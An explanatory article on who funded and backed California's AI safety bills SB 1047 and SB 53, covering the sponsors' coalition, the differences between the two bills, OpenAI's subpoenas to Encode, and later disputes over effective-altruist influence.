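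Almost no evidence supports the claim in the case of Economic Security California Action. Its national parent, Economic Security Project, names donors who gave $5,000 or more in 2024 in *Our Supporters*. Three gave at least $1 million each: Ballmer Group, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, and Chris Hughes with Sean Eldridge. Hughes co-founded the project. The list does not include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund or the Omidyar Network.

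Older grants fit the same pattern. The Hewlett Foundation's *Economic Security Project* records a $500,000 grant in July 2022 for a campaign in favour of public investment. In November 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $1 million, partly to explore "public options", government services that put pressure on private suppliers. CalCompute was an idea of this type. The Ford grant doesn't mention AI, but it shows that the Economic Security Project had its own reasons for wanting a public computing cluster.

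The donor list includes two anonymous donors, one of whom gave between $500,000 and $999,999. That donor could be Ford, which the list omits. Grantable's *Economic Security Project Inc*, which compiles tax filings but hides the funders' names, includes a $500,000 payment in 2024 whose stated purpose matches that of Ford's grant word for word. It also shows $100,000 in 2024 from an unknown funder for a meeting on AI resources that would benefit the public, and puts the group's total grants between 2020 and 2024 at $30.9 million. These records cover the national charity, and its Californian advocacy arm may have had other donors. A gift from someone in EA is therefore possible, but no named EA donor has been found.

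Alexander joked on Astral Codex Ten that Economic Security California Action "isn't part of our conspiracy". He implied that CAIS was an ally; he admires its founder and calls its side "ours". The remark is useful evidence about Economic Security California Action because he made it in passing, to readers who would not have minded if all three sponsors had been allies.

### Who else supported the bill

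Tan's jibe would have fairly described much of the coalition in the spring. In April, the California Senate Judiciary Committee listed 38 supporters besides the three sponsors. Many worked on AI safety, including Redwood Research, FAR AI and student groups at Harvard and MIT. At least seven of the 38 received some of Tallinn's money in 2024 or 2025. Most of that money came after they endorsed the bill, so the overlap suggests that they belonged to the same circle as Tallinn rather than that he paid for their support.

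The committee wrote in its summary that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. The list of supporters included startups, among them the AI developer Imbue, but only one labour organisation, a district council of the Iron Workers. It also included a California chapter of Indivisible, a network of progressive activists. The nine listed opponents were all business or industry groups.

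By September the coalition was much broader. In their joint release after the veto, the sponsors named the Service Employees International Union and the National Organization for Women, which few people would call effective altruist organisations, along with SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions and the Latino Community Foundation. They also counted more than 70 academic researchers, at least 120 employees of leading AI companies and more than 180 artists.

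Ball wrote in August, before the sponsors published that list, and he was right that the opposition was wide. Although he acknowledged that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field, supported the bill, he treated them as a handful who lent credibility to EA rhetoric, and he described the startups that agreed with them as "often EA-aligned". But if agreeing with the movement about AI risk makes someone part of it, the bill could never have had much outside support.

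Ordinary voters' support for the bill is harder to dismiss in this way, because the people polled were plainly not all effective altruists. Alexander reports that after opponents released a slanted poll, people on both sides agreed on a fair wording for a new one, which found that Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. That is lower than the 77 percent the sponsors liked to quote, but more believable because opponents helped write the question.

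After the veto, Ball said in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten that Encode Justice had recruited more than 100 members of SAG-AFTRA to support SB 1047. He said that these "literal actors" knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some of them dismissed it but supported the bill anyway. In his view, they disliked technology in general and would back anything that "hurts AI".

Alexander partly agreed. He thought SAG-AFTRA's letter to Newsom made the union sound worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, and willing to support almost any bill against AI. He wrote that a later open letter showed more specific interest in existential risk. He also pointed out that Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the cause's consistent allies in Hollywood, is a long-time effective altruist.

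Ball's description may be unfair to many of those who signed, since the quoted passage offers no evidence of what most of them knew. But if he was right, his August argument is weaker, because actors who didn't believe in catastrophic risk and supported the bill because they feared for their work were supporters from outside EA. He could still say that they backed it for poor reasons, but that is a different complaint from saying that they did not exist. The favourable articles that Alexander found in two socialist magazines, *Jacobin* and *Current Affairs*, also show support from outside EA. *Jacobin* presented the fight as one between capitalism and humanity, a description most effective altruists would be unlikely to use.

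### What a sponsor's motives can show

A bill's supporters may have an obvious motive, and the bill may still do good. Judging it requires looking at its text and its likely effects. Ball's serious objections to SB 1047 do not depend on who wrote the bill or who paid CAIS. He argued that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from releasing powerful open-source models, and that such models probably could not meet state guidelines.

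Motives matter when legislators have to take a sponsor's word for something. A group that believes AI may kill everyone could overestimate the danger, or accept trade-offs that other people would refuse, so legislators have good reason to get a second opinion on its claims about risk. Motives also matter more when a law leaves decisions for later, because the people who helped write it may end up advising those who apply it, or applying it themselves. Ball raised this second worry, and it had some basis, because even the final bill left it to a state agency to update which models were covered and to write rules for auditors.

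Ball's most concrete example was Dan Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS. While the bill was going through the legislature, Hendrycks co-founded a startup that, Ball wrote, might sell services to help companies comply with it. This was a conflict of interest. A person who helps to write a legal duty should not own part of a business that could profit from it, because legislators and the public cannot tell whether the prospect of profit influences him.

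After Pirate Wires covered the startup, Hendrycks announced that he would divest. Alexander says that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million in AI company equity, and presents this as proof that he is incorruptible. It does suggest that money was not his main reason for supporting the bill. But he still had a conflict of interest during the months when he held the shares, and he acted only after journalists had raised the matter. If Calvin's account is right, though, the detailed rules for auditors, an obvious source of compliance work, came from Assembly committees and not from CAIS.

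Opponents of the bill also had interests. Alexander quotes a report that Fei-Fei Li, whose criticism influenced Pelosi and other House Democrats, had founded a billion-dollar AI startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. Li may have been sincere, and her argument about open models deserved an answer either way.

After the veto, Ball was open to parts of the bill that he had accused CAIS of drafting. In the passage Alexander quotes, he called the AI safety movement, on the whole, a long-term friend of people who want technological progress, and suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces. He proposed that the two camps discuss audits of the most advanced models, protection for whistleblowers and transparency requirements, all of which were already in the bill. He expected that real effort on any one of them would produce something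 sensible.

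## The sponsors after the veto (October 2024 to December 2026)

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a working group to advise on what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill, was one of the group's three leaders. The group's final report, published on 17 June 2025, endorsed no particular legislation but favoured making companies disclose how they manage risks, an approach it called "trust, but verify". Three weeks later, Senator Scott Wiener expanded a smaller bill of his, SB 53, to follow that advice. SB 53 already protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, according to his press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

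Encode Justice, now called Encode, and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53 as well. The Secure AI Project took the place of the CAIS Action Fund. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, does not list CAIS or its Action Fund even among the supporters. The organisation that Ball had accused of drafting SB 1047 therefore had no formal part in its successor. Other AI safety groups did support it, including Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, and so did the service employees' union, Common Sense Media, several parents' groups and Anthropic. (Encode appears on the list three times, under three names.)

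### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Like SB 1047, SB 53 focuses on catastrophic harm from the largest models, but it mostly requires developers to disclose how they are addressing that risk.

| Subject | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above a computing threshold that cost more than $100 million to train | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
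| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Safety plan | Required, with a redacted version published | Required, with a redacted version published |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable, and a means of shutdown | No such rules |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
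| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the computing cost of training, 30 percent for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047's maximum fine for a first violation would have been about $10 million for a model that had just reached the bill's cost threshold, ten times the limit in SB 53.

SB 53 also dropped the duty of reasonable care and the Attorney General's power to seek damages. A September 2025 press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, said that SB 53 did "not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The state can fine a large developer that fails to publish its plan, report a serious incident or follow its own plan. But the law sets no standard for how good the plan must be, so a developer with a poor plan can comply by following it honestly.

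Wiener had wanted audits in SB 53 too, starting in 2030. He removed them in September to meet opponents' concerns, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that they matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors, including the outside testers who might find a problem first. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

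Encode did claim one gain, the coverage of models that large developers use internally. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from these models, by default every three months. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that this coverage resulted primarily from Encode negotiating hard against companies that wanted it removed. Industry associations objected to the reports in their letter to the committee, which makes her account more believable. The companies also gained from the September amendments, which made the information confidential instead of public.

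Economic Security California Action got CalCompute again in SB 53, but still only as a plan that depends on money from the legislature. Wiener said in his September press release that SB 53 "establishes a public cloud compute cluster", repeating an exaggeration Olle and Gandhi had made about SB 1047. A 14-member consortium from universities, unions, public-interest groups and the technology field will write the plan, and should place the cluster at the University of California if possible. Its report is due by 1 January 2027. The university may accept private donations for the cluster, so the Future of Life Institute's 2024 warning about money from regulated companies still applies. SB 53 left out the group's earlier pricing rules for cloud companies.

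Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, a year after his veto. He had faulted SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 also covers only the largest models and adds a revenue test. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies pointed out this narrow coverage, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with a powerful model. They also quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on developer size. Newsom may have minded the narrow coverage less because SB 53's duties were light, or it may never have been his main reason for the veto.

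### Revanur on what SB 1047 achieved

Qureshi interviewed Revanur for 80,000 Hours on 26 and 28 May 2026 and put to her a sceptic's case that Encode's advocacy had perhaps made little difference. On this view, SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, and it passed after the release of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had made people more worried about AI.

Revanur called these "all fair critiques". She said that Sacramento was already anxious about the new models, that Newsom's working group had supplied the core of SB 53, and that the victory had not come against all odds. She also acknowledged that the sponsors had negotiated away the audits, which she considered central to the bill.

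But Revanur argued that SB 1047 had prepared the way for SB 53. During the earlier campaign, Encode Justice had recruited unions and Hollywood actors, got legislators used to the idea of regulating frontier AI, and built a working relationship with Wiener's office. The bill had also caught Newsom's attention, and he responded by convening the working group. She thought one could even argue that SB 53 needed SB 1047 to pass as it did.

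Her best evidence is the working group, which Newsom convened in the month of the veto. The Assembly committee described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. This shows that SB 1047 mattered, but it is weaker evidence of how much the sponsors did, since Wiener and the bill's opponents also shaped what Newsom heard. SB 1047 may also have served partly as a warning. Anthropic told the committee that it supported SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Revanur came close to agreeing when she said that the word "liability" had been politically toxic, and that there was "some story" on which SB 1047 had set the cause back by being too aggressive too soon.

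Qureshi also asked whether a weak California law might lower the standard for everyone else. Revanur replied that Illinois had, the day before, passed a bill requiring independent audits. In her view, states feel safer acting once another has gone first, and Congress must offer more than the state laws already do if it wants their supporters to accept a federal law. Governor Pritzker later signed the Illinois bill, SB 315. Illinois is a good counterexample to the fear that other states would go no further than California, although one state does not show that others will follow.

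### OpenAI's subpoenas

Nathan Calvin left the CAIS Action Fund for Encode in 2024 and became its general counsel. People who suspected effective altruists of running the campaign could now point to a direct personal link between the two sponsors. The next company to investigate Encode, however, was looking for ties to someone else.

In early 2025 Encode, which was not a party to the case, filed an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief supported some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. That August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which also subpoenaed Encode.

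The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #15*, a post hostile to the company, reproduced the nine requests, which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had made public. They asked for:

- documents on any part that Musk or his associates had played in founding, funding or coordinating with Encode
- communications with Musk, the Future of Life Institute, Meta or Mark Zuckerberg about OpenAI or the lawsuit
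- the identity of every funder of Encode, with amounts and dates
- documents about OpenAI's governance, an open letter on its restructuring, and any bid to buy the company
- all documents and communications about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI.

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to tell the story on X on 10 October. He explained in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) that he had not wanted coverage of the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. He wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and that nobody there had ever spoken to Musk. Besides asking about Musk, OpenAI had demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. A request limited to Musk might have been in good faith, but Calvin believed the company was using the lawsuit as a pretext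 to intimidate its critics.

Kwon replied that Encode had been among the first outsiders to side with Musk, that its funding had not been "fully disclosed", and that this raised legitimate questions about whether a competitor was behind it. He called subpoenas routine and said the request for "all" documents on SB 53 was standard wording, which the lawyers on each side then negotiate down. He added that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

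Kwon was literally right about the funding, because Encode does not publish the amounts, but his wider explanation is less convincing. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and now opposed its restructuring, pointed out that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. He also named three other groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed. All three had campaigned against the restructuring, but none had filed a brief in the Musk case. OpenAI may not have formally opposed SB 53, but it had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined frameworks such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements.

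Even a demand that lawyers later narrow is a burden for a group with three full-time employees. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode had worried about its conversations with legislators leaking. Some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable too. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

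The legal process settled little. Encode objected to OpenAI's request for documents and handed over nothing. Kwon said Calvin's lawyers had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. He also said the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of OpenAI's questions unanswered. Calvin reported that a magistrate judge had rebuked OpenAI for its conduct in gathering evidence in the Musk case, but he described this as a broader criticism. Neither man cited a ruling on whether OpenAI was entitled to Encode's documents. OpenAI publicly produced no evidence of funding from Musk.

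In 2024, Tan and Ball had thought that Encode Justice's allies sincerely believed in AI catastrophe and had rich donors who shared the belief. OpenAI instead suspected that a commercial rival was paying groups to appear to believe it. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI attorney, asking whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Calvin replied that OpenAI found it hard to believe that Encode's people "actually care about this". That is a reasonable reply to the charge of working for Musk, but it doesn't answer Tan and Ball, who took the group's sincerity for granted.

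The known grants from the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support part of the 2024 claim, but they don't show that Musk controlled Encode. OpenAI had some reason to ask about the Future of Life Institute because it was a funder, but the institute had already published its grant by then.

Relations between Encode and OpenAI have since improved. After Calvin's thread, Revanur said in a conciliatory statement that it was reasonable for OpenAI to have worried about collusion. Qureshi suggested this looked like appeasement. Revanur answered that Encode would meet OpenAI's lobbyists over every state bill and needed to be able to work with them. By May 2026 OpenAI had backed the Illinois bill, including its provisions on audits. Revanur mostly credited pressure from OpenAI's employees and outside groups, and a realisation that fighting all regulation was not working.

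### From student volunteers to professional lobbying

Encode is no longer the network of students that Revanur described in early 2024. She told 80,000 Hours that turning the work of unpaid high-school and college volunteers into political results had been very hard. She had also become uneasy about claiming to speak for the public, whose views on AI are varied and often unformed. Encode now brings together groups that already have a position, such as social conservatives, musicians who fear voice cloning, and parents whose children died after using AI companions, and lets them speak for themselves. In the summer of 2026 Encode's website listed ten people, seven of them in Washington.

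Encode says it helped pass New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety measures and report serious incidents within 72 hours. SB 53 usually allows 15 days. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also had much larger fines, up to $10 million for a first violation. Revanur named the legislators Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes as the act's leaders and did not say which parts Encode had influenced, so Encode's role is harder to assess than in California, where it was a formal sponsor.

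Encode's largest campaign has been against federal preemption, in which Congress would override state rules on AI. In the summer of 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". Encode says it built, and still runs, the coalition that defeated the ban. Revanur shares the credit with Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, and says her colleague Adam Billen holds monthly calls for hundreds of allies. The 98-vote margin makes it impossible to tell how much any one organisation mattered.

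This campaign is in tension with Gandhi's 2024 suggestion to the House Democrats that they override California's rules with a federal law. Encode now holds that Congress should override state laws only with something stronger. The two statements are compatible, but Encode has much more to lose from preemption now that it has state laws to defend.

Wiener will soon be able to vote on the question himself. In November 2026 he was elected to succeed Nancy Pelosi, one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, in the House, according to The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*.

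### The effective altruism charge returns

By then the Trump administration had made effective altruism a target. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September, and that a senior Pentagon official had called the movement's ideology "dangerous". The attacks were aimed at the movement and at AI regulation in general.

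In October 2026, the Stanford Review published an article aimed partly at Encode, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. His main evidence was an open letter from employees of leading AI companies, which Encode and another nonprofit, Guidelight AI Standards, had helped to organise. He linked Guidelight to effective altruism through its leaders' careers and donations, and Encode through its funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

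The funding is real, and Revanur's remarks suggest that Encode has grown closer to AI safety circles since 2024. She advised would-be advocates to seek people out at Constellation, a workspace for AI safety researchers, and praised that community for being right when others were wrong. But Encode disclosed the funding on its website, where Wang found it, and the letter acknowledged Encode's help. Wang also overstated what the signatories wanted. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose 1,171 signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, asks the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but does not ask the government to slow AI development.

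Encode regularly answers questions about its backers by citing its policy of refusing money from companies and their executives. Its *Donate* page adds that rank-and-file employees of all the frontier AI companies have donated. The policy addresses the fear of corporate control better than it does O'Leary's question, because an employee of one AI company may also have a financial interest in how the law treats that company's rivals. The policy does not exclude foundations or donors connected with effective altruism.
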